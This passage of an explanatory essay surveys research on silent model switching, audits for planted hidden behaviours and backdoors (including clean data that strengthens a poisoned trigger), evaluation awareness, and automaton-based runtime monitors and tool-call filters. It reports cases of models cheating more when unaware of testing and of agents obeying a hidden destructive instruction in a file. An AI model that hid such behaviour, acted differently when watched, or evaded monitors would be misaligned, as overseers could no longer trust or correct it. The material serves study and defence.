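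The model's own account doesn't help much either. Schirano reported that Claude said "it was a mistake" when he confronted it. Breunig points out that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even when its work was good, so the apology is no evidence of sabotage. A denial would be equally weak evidence. The model normally can't see the provider's server records, so it can invent an explanation, as ChatGPT invented a safety report for Allan Brooks. Asking can still turn up a forgotten instruction, which the user can then check in the record.

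Arbus asked users to send their session numbers so that Anthropic could look up individual sessions. But users would have to trust Anthropic's reading of its own records, which the silent safeguards in June had made harder. Screenshots of the outdated system card were circulating again, five months after Anthropic withdrew the policy.

### What an announcement has to contain

A label with the model's name would have solved the problem with ChatGPT's router, but it would not have revealed Fable 5's silent limit, because Fable 5 did write the weakened replies. Each reply therefore needs an identifier for the whole configuration, including the weights, any steering or extra weights, and any text the provider added to the prompt. The provider can keep the details private as long as the identifier changes whenever one of them does. Providers adjust their prompts often, so most changes belong in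 a record that users can consult, but a notice should appear on the screen when the user's own message has caused a switch.

The user also needs to know why a request was blocked. A sample response to a blocked request from AWS, which sells access to Claude, includes the model's name, a refusal code, the category "cyber" and a one-sentence explanation. The category for frontier model development is "frontier_llm", and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. A developer who sees that category knows to try another model or report an error instead of looking for a bug in the program.

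Telling users only the broad category of a blocked request reveals little about the classifier's exact rules, but any notice lets an attacker probe them. Anthropic now charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, including those about frontier model development, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of 10 dollars per million input tokens, a thousand failed attempts of 2,000 tokens each would cost 20 dollars. That would hardly deter a well-funded laboratory, so the classifier still has to be robust.

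Finally, users need a log that gives the time, configuration, reason and affected reply for each switch. Pilots miss about a third of the mode changes on their displays, and nobody is watching when an agent works overnight. A log would also let an evaluator separate the 90 from the 60 in the earlier example. In some of its products, Anthropic records an event in the session whenever a fallback occurs. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers a stricter option. According to the institute, if the evaluator doesn't name a fallback model, Inspect reports a blocked question as a refusal, with its category, so the evaluator can't mistake it for a poor answer.

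A log contains only what the provider chooses to record, and a provider that wanted to weaken answers secretly would leave those changes out. An outside auditor could look for missing entries by sending test requests that should trigger each safeguard and comparing the user's log with the provider's server records.

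## Planted hidden behaviours and the audits that look for them

Training can leave a hidden behaviour in a model's weights that won't appear in a provider's log, even if the log records switches between models. An auditor has to find such a behaviour by examining the model, and needs to know how far to trust the method. The dispute over whether Claude sabotages AI research can't be used to test a method, because outsiders don't know the right answer. Researchers therefore plant a hidden behaviour in a model and check whether an audit finds it. They call the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

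### Seven planted behaviours

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested their audit on eight fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Seven versions have a hidden behaviour, and the eighth is a control with nothing planted. They made five of the versions themselves and took the other three from earlier research. Of those three, one adds French phrases, one imitates a terminal and one phrases its replies as requests.

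| Training examples | Behaviour the model acquired |
|---|---|
| A rare marker in the prompt, then a reply in French | switches to French after the marker |
| A French phrase in the prompt, then French phrases in the reply | adds French phrases to English replies |
| A personal aside in the prompt, then a reply laid out like a computer terminal | uses that layout after such asides |
| A word-counting task, then a reply phrased as a request for help | phrases replies as requests for cooperation |
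| Trivia questions with wrong answers | gives false answers to direct questions of any kind |
| Fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, other recipes safe | gives dangerous advice when the sea comes up |
| Numbers paired with names of former German cities | brings up German nationalism and the Nazi era |

The last three models' behaviour went well beyond their training examples. Mentioning the sea switches the sixth model's mode, and a user who does so can see the word but has no reason to think it matters.

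### Making a model describe itself

When asked whether they do anything unusual, these models mostly describe themselves as ordinary assistants. Kutsyk and Zieliński change this by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They first record the model's activations on up to 500 of the model's training prompts and on the same number of ordinary prompts. Subtracting the average activations for one set from those for the other gives a direction *v* for the behaviour, much as Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis.

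They then train the adapter on 37 general questions about the model's habits. Each comes with the start of an answer, such as "One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". The training minimises

(error in the text) + max(0, 0.2 − cos(*h*, *v*)) + 10 · max(0, τ − cos(*h*, *s*))

where *h* stands for the model's current activations and cos for cosine similarity. The first term keeps the answers fluent. The second pushes the activations towards the behaviour's direction until the similarity reaches 0.2, so that the behaviour influences the answer. On its own, this could make the model reply in French instead of mentioning that it does so. The third term prevents that with a floor τ along another direction, *s*, which separates describing a habit in plain English from acting it out. When the researchers removed any of the three terms, or replaced *v* with a random direction,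 the correct reports largely disappeared.

### How often the reports are right

Kutsyk and Zieliński asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the behaviour. The average hit rate was 0.66. The closest existing method, from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), scored 0.39. It trains a single adapter on hundreds of models with planted behaviours, then attaches it to new models. Both averages include the control, where the behaviour was only a harmless tendency to give thorough answers. Without the control, the rates are about 0.65 and 0.40.

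The older method was erratic, scoring 1.00 on the model that adds French phrases and 0.00 on the one that switches to French. For the behaviour of adding French phrases, changing only the settings of the original fine-tuning lowered the older method's score from 1.00 to 0.10, while the new method's score stayed between 0.61 and 0.81.

A method whose answers are usually wrong can still reach a hit rate of 0.66. A question counts as a hit if at least one of five answers is right, so if each answer were right only one time in five, 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, of the questions would be hits. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour has to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and 29% of all the new method's answers confidently described a behaviour that the model didn't have, compared with 59% for the older method.

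The adapter's reports depended on what the model had learned, rather than just repeating the training data, which the auditor has anyway. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked this by auditing the French-switching model at five stages of its fine-tuning. The data were the same throughout, but the hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had barely learned to switch, and above 0.50 once it switched reliably. For the model trained on false trivia, an automated judge also classed 420 of 500 answers as describing a general habit of saying untrue things. Across the last three models, independent raters accepted only about 30% of the answers that the judge had classed this way, so the true count is probably much lower.

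The method also needs the fine-tuning data, and Kutsyk and Zieliński tested it only on models that had learned from example answers, without reinforcement learning. Its most serious limitation is that it identifies what the model does in a hidden mode but not what triggers that mode. Reports that described the behaviour correctly often included an invented trigger, such as a greeting in Spanish.

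### Audits without the training data

An outside auditor often has access only to the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models for testing audits under this constraint. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained further to keep it from confessing. An AI agent investigates each model and submits ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeds if any guess is right.

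With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many different openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text. But this tool worked mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

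Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reached 59% on the same 56 models. They reported 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues' figure of 58.0% would reduce the lead to one point. These percentages can't be compared with the 0.66 above, because making ten guesses about a model is a different test from giving five answers to a question.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a hidden behaviour by measuring how fast a model learns it. They train the model on open examples of the suspected behaviour but let only a small share of the adjustable weights change, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn it faster than one that doesn't. They tried this on five pairs of models, each with one model that had a planted behaviour and a control that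 didn't. Ten standard ways of prompting a model to reveal hidden behaviour failed to distinguish the planted models from the controls, but limited training distinguished them in all five pairs.

This audit works without the original training data or the trigger, but the auditor has to guess the behaviour first. When the training data are available, the self-report method could supply a guess, and limited training could then test it. Neither method would find the trigger, so the provider still couldn't warn users when the mode was about to start.

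### Clean data that completes a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Possible defences include inspecting the training data to prevent backdoors and adding plenty of clean data to weaken them, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where adding clean data strengthened them.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained numbers and no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and to none of the questions that didn't. Longer training on the original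 5,000 examples did not have this effect.

The explanation they propose is that each of the 5,000 examples contains both the number task and the name, so training could link the habit of answering in German to either. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change to the model, and the habit then stays invisible in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve number lists. The clean examples contain the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In a simple statistical model of this process, the share of the habit that appears in a conversation mentioning the name is

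*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *n*_c))

where *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*_c is the number of similar clean ones, and *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists each link. With the values the researchers chose for illustration (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000.

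The effect also occurred with a harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that gamed a grading rule, under a system prompt that asked for such answers. When the training set contained only these examples, 6.7% of the model's replies to unrelated questions under that system prompt were misaligned, for example hostile or dangerous, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training set was clean examples, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary assistant prompt it was 4.5%, so a test using only the ordinary prompt would have found nothing unusual.

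An auditor can't show that a batch of data is safe by training a model on that batch alone, because the batch's effect depends on what else is in the training set. However, with enough poisoned examples, one small Gemma model learned to answer Michael in German from those examples alone, without any clean data. The evidence comes from small models and from poisoned data that the researchers made themselves.

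### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an auditor tests the finished model in *n* independent conversations and finds no failures. The earlier calculation for 1,000 conversations works for any *n*. When the failure rate *p* is small, the chance of seeing no failures is about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 conversations without a failure.

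This limit applies to the average over conversations like those in the test. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 mentions Michael, and the model answers 72% of those in German. The overall failure rate is 0.036%, well below 1 in 1,000, and a test of 3,000 conversations has a 34% chance of finding no failures. The auditor's statement about the average would be correct, but most users who gave their name as Michael would get replies in German.

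Conversation length matters in the same way. If a mode first appears at turn 200, a test of 3,000 conversations with twenty turns each covers 60,000 turns without ever reaching that mode. The test would also miss persona drift that sets in late. To bound the mode's rate at 1 in 1,000 long conversations, the auditor needs 3,000 conversations that reach turn 200, or at least 600,000 turns. If only one ordinary conversation in a hundred gets that far, a random sample would need about 300,000 conversations.

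The trials also have to be independent. An auditor might write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times. If a failure depends almost entirely on the scenario, those 3,000 runs count as only about 30 independent trials, and the limit is 10% instead of 0.1%. A grader that catches only half of the failures doubles the limit.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes making the sample more realistic by simulating the new model's deployment from real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. These conversations are likely to include names, subjects and lengths that a test author wouldn't think of, but the test would still lack any trigger that didn't appear in them.

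### When the model recognises a test

A realistic sample also helps with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), the leading models distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, being tested is a trigger, and the auditor's 3,000 conversations may all come from the mode the model uses during tests rather than the one it uses with real users.

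A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared behaviour in tests and in real use at OpenAI. They measured how often AI agents on long tasks properly handled a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results considerably, and giving it a wrong purpose lowered them. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

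A smaller experiment found the more worrying kind of error, in which a test understates bad behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts at a task designed to tempt it to cheat, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The result comes from a single task, and the author calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

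Auditors therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave better in tests. They have to measure how each model's behaviour differs in tests, and published results often omit this measurement. Anthropic's investigators examined the internal activations of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they judged that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5.

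Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test, so counting mentions will miss some cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model with a planted marker that labels each case of recognition. Researchers can then score a detection method case by case, as they do with other planted behaviours.

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

These scores are useful only if planted behaviours resemble those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* on 61 small models made with seven training techniques. How easily tools could read a behaviour from the activations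 depended strongly on the technique. Behaviours were often harder to read when the researchers mixed the planted examples into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a behaviour would arise by accident.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) showed that planting often damages a model's general abilities. In one group of 19 planted models, a tool that reads likely words from the middle layers picked up the behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Testing a tool on damaged models could therefore underrate it. Because the two biases point in opposite directions, adjusting a tool's score on planted models by a fixed amount can't predict how it would do on a natural behaviour.

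Shenoy and colleagues tested an adapter that normally learns on copies of a clean model and is then used to find something that later training added. Used this way, it correctly described two planted behaviours in 22% and 26% of its answers, respectively. When the behaviour was already in the model they copied, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A provider auditing its own main model is in the second situation, because it has no clean version to start from.

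Kane and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that an audit can carry over to behaviours nobody planted, since they tried theirs on two of them. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and a newer Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. With 5% of the adjustable weights free to change in training, Qwen scored 64% as high on false claims about code as it did with all of them free. The equivalent figure was 0% for lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had failed to provoke. Gemma likewise needed fewer free weights to learn to express distress than two models of similar size.

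The Qwen result has another possible explanation. An angry outburst is far from anything the model usually writes, while a false claim about running code looks much like a normal answer. The model might therefore learn outbursts more slowly whether or not it has a hidden tendency towards them. The comparison of Gemma with other models is stronger because it tests the same behaviour in each.

Both audits also benefited from a known answer. The share of weights that best separated the models varied by experiment. It was 3% to 10% for most of the planted pairs, 10% to 20% for the AuditBench models, and 15% to 25% when Gemma was compared with other models. An auditor who didn't know whether a behaviour was there could see a difference at one setting and none at another, and would need a rule, fixed in advance, for which result to believe.

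## Monitors that track a conversation or an agent with an automaton

An audit looks for a hidden behaviour in a model, usually before anyone relies on it. A runtime monitor follows the system while people use it, so it can sometimes stop a harmful action even if the audit missed the cause. Several recent monitors use an automaton much like Rushby's, with a small set of states and rules for moving between them. The designer derives the states from a source such as recordings, expert judgement or written rules, and this choice largely determines what the monitor can guarantee.

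A user could also try to do without a monitor and simply describe the modes to the assistant.

### Modes declared in a prompt

*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) reports a case in which a designer wrote a long prompt that gave a commercial assistant three modes. In analytical mode, the assistant was to reason normally; in emotional mode, it could draw on a file about the designer's values and attachments; and in meta mode, it was to analyse the system itself. The prompt also included confirmation steps for every switch and an instruction to ignore the personal file outside emotional mode.

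The modes didn't stay separate. According to Cheng and Song, the personal file kept influencing the assistant in meta mode. Within 48 hours of finishing the prompt, the designer was letting the assistant make decisions. The designer asked a friend for criticism from a human, then replied with text the assistant had written. The friend noticed something was off about the reply.

Cheng and Song blame the way attention works. A model scores each part of its context and weights that part in proportion to *e* raised to the score. An instruction to ignore a file can lower the file's score, but it can't reduce its weight to zero. If the instruction scores 2 and the file scores −3, for example, the file still gets 0.7% of the weight. This shows that the file can influence a reply, but not that the influence is large enough to matter. Cheng and Song accept that models follow such instructions far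 more reliably than chance.

The designer then built a second version, in which changing mode meant deleting the conversation and opening a new one. In a hybrid automaton this would be a reset to an empty context, as in Microsoft's turn limit. The designer reported no similar trouble with this version, but it also left out some of the original material. The case involves one person, who had gone without sleep and has bipolar disorder, and Cheng and Song can't rule out that a hypomanic episode explains part of what happened. It is weak evidence about how people react to such systems, but the technical point is sounder: nothing outside the model enforces a mode that exists only as text in the prompt.

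### States learned from an agent's traces

A monitor outside the model needs its own states. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues learn these states from traces, or records of what an agent did (*Automata from Agent Traces*, 2026). Their program reduces each message to a short label, such as the name of the tool the agent used. It then arranges all the recorded sequences in a tree and merges all points that follow the same action.

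Suppose a coding agent's trace is "user, search, edit, search, execute". The tree has two points for "search", one before the edit and one after it. Merging them gives a single search state with arrows to both "edit" and "execute", and the automaton contains a loop between searching and editing. Finally, the program deletes any transition that occurred only once across all the traces, unless it is the only way out of a state.

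The automaton has one state per label, plus a starting state, which gave between 7 and 43 states for twelve public collections of traces. Each automaton took at most about a tenth of a second to build. The automata could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in traces that weren't used to build them. They rejected nearly all the shuffled traces they were tested on, so they capture something about the order of an agent's actions.

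Merging by the last action puts an agent that has just made its first edit in the same state as one that has just made its fortieth. This works well for predicting the next action. Across five of the collections, knowing the state reduced the average uncertainty about the next action from 2.44 bits to 0.93, and methods that used longer histories reduced it only to about 0.73.

Checking whether a run follows only the automaton's transitions predicts failure no better than chance, because failing agents take the same kinds of steps as successful ones. Cho and colleagues therefore had to add other measurements, such as how often a run visits each state and how surprising its transitions are.

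The automaton's structure wouldn't reveal a silent change of model either. Cho and colleagues learned one automaton from four models doing the same customer-service tasks, and it replayed each model's traces perfectly. The tools and tasks seem to determine which action can follow which. The models differed in how often they took each transition, so a monitor would have to track those frequencies to detect a swap.

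### Why an F1 of 0.904 can mean very little

Cho and colleagues also tested a simple monitor on SWE-agent, a system that repairs software. The monitor tracks the agent's "cycle rate", a measure of how much it goes round in circles, and raises an alarm when the rate is too high. It also counts the different states the agent has visited. On average, the alarm came 32% of the way through a run.

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of failures that the monitor catches. This monitor had a precision of 85.9% and a recall of 95.5%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.904. Cho and colleagues note that, because 84.3% of the runs failed, a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have a precision of 84.3%, a recall of 100% and a slightly higher F1 of 0.914.

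Lift is the monitor's precision divided by this base rate, or 85.9 / 84.3 = 1.02. A flagged run was therefore only 2% more likely to fail than a run picked at random. The test set had 400 runs, so the percentages imply the following counts. The last two rows use the cycle rate alone.

| Alarm rule | Failures flagged (of 337) | Successes flagged (of 63) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 337 | 63 | 84.3% | 0.914 |
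| Combined monitor | 322 | 53 | 85.9% | 0.904 |
| Cycle rate above 0.750 | 287 | 45 | 86.4% | 0.858 |
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 38 | 0 | 100% | 0.203 |

If an operator stopped every run that the combined monitor flagged, the agent would finish 10 tasks successfully instead of 63. Even the balanced setting, which catches 85.2% of failures at 86.4% precision, flags 71% of the successful runs. Cho and colleagues suggest using this setting to alert a human, but it would raise an alarm on 332 of the 400 runs.

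The strictest setting is more useful. It catches only 11.3% of failures, but all 38 of its alarms were correct, and the chance of picking 38 failures in a row at random is about 0.2%. However, the test included only 63 successes, so by the same arithmetic as for clean tests, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 5%. At that rate, an agent that fails on 1% of its tasks would trigger about 40 false alarms for each failure caught.

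The rule also doesn't hold for every kind of task. Failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, but in a set of web-browsing tasks the successful runs looped more. "Failure" here means that the agent didn't complete its task, not that it did something unsafe. On the one collection with safety labels, the full set of measurements ranked a random unsafe run above a random safe one 89% of the time, but only after the run had finished.

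Cho and colleagues also classify 97% of SWE-agent's failures as sudden. This would favour a monitor that checks each step over one that adds up small changes, such as the cumulative sum described earlier. However, they identified gradual failures by looking for a steady decline in how well the automaton could replay a run. Nearly all runs replay almost perfectly, so this measure would miss most kinds of gradual drift.

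### A Markov chain that estimates future risk

A monitor can intervene earlier if it estimates where a run is heading. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that starts cooking and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Nothing is wrong yet, but the risk grows the longer the stove stays on.

In ProbGuard, an expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For the robot, these are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe. The program then counts transitions between states in recorded runs. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on in the next step 31 of those times, so the program estimates the probability of that transition as 31/184, or about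 17%.

The result is a Markov chain, an automaton with a probability on each arrow, in which the next state depends only on the current one. To illustrate how a monitor uses such a chain, suppose each turn in an assistant's conversations is either normal or strained, where "strained" means that the user is upset and the assistant has started to agree with everything.

| Current state | Next: normal | Next: strained | Next: unsafe | Conversation ends |
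|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Strained | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Let *n* be the chance that a conversation in the normal state ever becomes unsafe, and *s* the same chance from the strained state. Each equals the average over what can happen next:

*n* = 0.90*n* + 0.05*s*

*s* = 0.30*n* + 0.50*s* + 0.10

The first equation gives *n* = *s*/2. Substituting this into the second gives 0.35*s* = 0.10, so *s* = 2/7 and *n* = 1/7. The risk on the next turn of a strained conversation is 10%, but the eventual risk is about 29%, because the conversation can stay strained or become strained again.

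ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. Here that chance is 6/7 (86%) in the normal state and 5/7 (71%) in the strained one. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would interrupt every conversation at the first turn. With 0.8, it would interrupt a conversation when it becomes strained. Half of all conversations do, and 5 in 7 of those would have ended safely without the interruption. With 0.7, the monitor would never interrupt.

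A hidden mode can make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose compaction removes the user's early doubts from the context, and a strained conversation then becomes unsafe with probability 0.30 instead of 0.10 and returns to normal with probability 0.10 instead of 0.30. The true risk from the strained state is then 2/3, but the monitor still reports 2/7 because the facts it uses haven't changed. Wang and Wei acknowledge that facts that omit relevant history can bias the estimates, and that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover this error.

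The guarantee, which bounds the difference between the estimated and the true risk, also needs a lot of data. For a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs each, but Wang and Wei used 30. In the invented chain, 30 conversations would contain about four unsafe endings on average, but could easily contain two or seven by chance.

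They did test whether the monitor helps in practice. A robot controlled by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini carried out simulated household tasks, and the monitor either stopped the robot or added a warning to its prompt:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
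| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the robot made it much safer, but the main drawback was that it completed fewer tasks. The warning prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and preserved four fifths of the completed tasks, but it relies on the model to heed it, which a model in a harmful hidden mode might not do.

Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on a simulated self-driving car, which doesn't use a language model. At one threshold, it warned of a collision up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the threshold with no false alarms, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead, and the shortest were too late to act on.

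The method is much less useful without facts supplied by an expert. Cho and colleagues applied ProbGuard's calculations to agent traces, using the last action as the state, and their own measurements predicted failure better on all five collections of traces. This advantage more likely comes from the extra information they used, such as message lengths and error rates, than from their merged states, which they partly credit. Both methods had practically the same states in this comparison.

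### Written rules that check each reply

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its states from rules that people write in advance. It is designed to catch users who try to get harmful help over several messages, none of which looks alarming alone. It describes each turn (a user message and the reply) with 15 yes-or-no facts. Ten rules define forbidden combinations of these facts, four within a single turn and six across two consecutive turns.

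A recipe assistant could use a harmless rule of the same kind: if a user mentions a nut allergy, the next reply must not suggest a recipe with nuts. Let *A* mean "the user mentions a nut allergy in this turn" and *N* mean "the reply suggests a recipe with nuts". The forbidden pattern is

**F**(*A* ∧ **X** *N*)

where **F** means "at some point", ∧ means "and", and **X** means "in the next turn". The automaton for it has three states:

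| Current state | Facts in the new turn | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | *A* | alert |
| Waiting | not *A* | waiting |
| Alert | *N* | violation |
| Alert | *A* but not *N* | alert |
| Alert | neither | waiting |
| Violation | anything | violation |

Suppose the user mentions the allergy in turn 1, which puts the automaton in the "alert" state, and asks for a dessert in turn 2. The assistant drafts a recipe for walnut cake. SpecGuard keeps the draft in a private buffer and tries the transition on a copy of the automaton. The copy reaches "violation", so the user never receives the draft. The provider can block it, replace it or ask a person to review it. The real automaton stays in "alert", ready to check another draft.

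If the user asks about wine in turn 2 and dessert in turn 3, this automaton has already returned to "waiting" and would allow the walnut cake. Li and colleagues handle longer gaps by adding facts that summarise the history, such as "the user mentioned an allergy earlier". A single-turn rule can then forbid nuts whenever that fact is true. This keeps the automata tiny, but the program that produces the facts must keep track of the history instead.

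Li and colleagues prove that each automaton reaches its violation state exactly when the sequence of facts, whatever its length, contains the forbidden pattern. The proof takes the facts as given, but a separate program has to extract them from the text. That program consists of 52 detectors that look for particular words and structures, plus six that link them across turns. If a user writes "cashews make my throat swell" and the detector doesn't recognise this as an allergy, *A* is false. The automaton then misses the violation and the user still gets the walnut cake, even though the theorem holds. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and measure the detectors' errors by experiment.

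They ran SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations from three test sets:

| Test set | Harmful conversations caught | Other conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% |

Four existing safety classifiers, which judged one turn at a time, caught at most 63% on any set. The two-turn rules account for part of the monitor's advantage over these classifiers. On SafeMTData, they caught 184 conversations that the single-turn rules had missed, with only five more false alarms.

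More than half of the test conversations were harmful, far more than in ordinary use. If only 1% were harmful, about 92% of the alarms on English conversations would be false. That share could be lower in practice, because the harmless conversations in a safety test are more borderline than most. However, Li and colleagues concede that publishing the rules could help attackers avoid them, and the people who designed the attacks in these test sets didn't know the rules.

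A written rule applies whatever mode the assistant is in, but only if someone has thought to write it. In Allan Brooks's case, a rule against encouraging a delusion would have been hard to write, but a rule against replies that claim to have reported the conversation to OpenAI would have been easy. Every such claim was false, so the detector could have flagged them all without judging the user's state of mind.

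Having a language model write the rules would add another source of error, because a checker can strictly enforce a rule that is wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of a model's translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

### A cap on risk that holds for any model

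The monitors described so far depend on how the assistant usually behaves or on a program that interprets its text. A filter on an agent's tool calls can work without either. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) place such a filter between the model and its tools. The filter has a list of permitted calls for each state and blocks all others. Every list includes stopping and handing over to a person.

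The states are again combinations of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it has received confirmation. To choose the permitted calls, the program works backwards from the unsafe states, much as the landing study did. Let *V*ₖ(*x*) be the highest possible chance of reaching an unsafe state within *k* more calls from state *x*. *V*₀ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and for any state that is neither unsafe nor stopped,

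*V*ₖ(*x*) = max over permitted calls *a* of Σ P(*y* | *x*, *a*) *V*ₖ₋₁(*y*)

where the sum runs over the possible next states *y*. In the landing study, the calculation assumed that the autopilot always made the best choice. Here it assumes that the model always makes the worst choice on the list. If the resulting risk exceeds the limit that an engineer has set, the program removes calls from the lists until it doesn't.

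For example, suppose an agent may make up to 20 calls in a shared folder. Reading a file is harmless, moving one has a 0.1% chance of permanently overwriting something, and deleting one has a 5% chance of destroying something a colleague needs. If the filter permits all three, the worst agent deletes a file every time, and the risk is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the filter forbids deleting, the worst agent moves a file every time, and the risk is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 2%.

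This limit can be calculated without knowing about any hidden mode, because drift, a change of model or a trigger can change only which call comes next, and the calculation already assumes the worst permitted call at every step. But ProbGuard's figure of 1/7 holds only while the assistant behaves as it did in the recordings.

In practice nobody knows the 0.1% exactly, so Baheri and Wei replace each probability with the worst value consistent with the logs. This can greatly raise the calculated risk. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and call, and 4,000 recorded moves include four overwrites. At 95% confidence, their formula adds about 3.2 percentage points to the observed 0.1%, and the limit for 20 moves rises from 2% to 49%. Getting it below 5% would take about 1.7 million recorded moves. Changing the tool so that it can't overwrite anything would be far easier, because the calculation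 can then leave out that outcome.

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. They built filters from 200 different sets of logs, and the true worst-case risk was within the calculated limit every time. In one detailed test the limit was 7.2% and the true worst case was 0.9%.

They then built a simulated file system in which an agent had to make an authorised change. The logs came from a careful scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler filter, which took the logged frequencies as exact, calculated a risk of zero and let a hostile agent cause harm every time. Their own filter assumes that a call untried in a given state could have any of its possible outcomes. It blocked the dangerous calls even though the data contained no examples of harm, and it forbade only 4.2% of the combinations of state and call.

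Finally, they tested the same filter on seven agents, six of them based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In some runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to do something destructive. Without the filter, the share of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the agent. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe. The largest model had followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 runs that contained it, which makes the instruction a trigger for a harmful mode. The filter had no information about the instruction but blocked the call that resulted from it.

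### Why tool calls suit this method better than words

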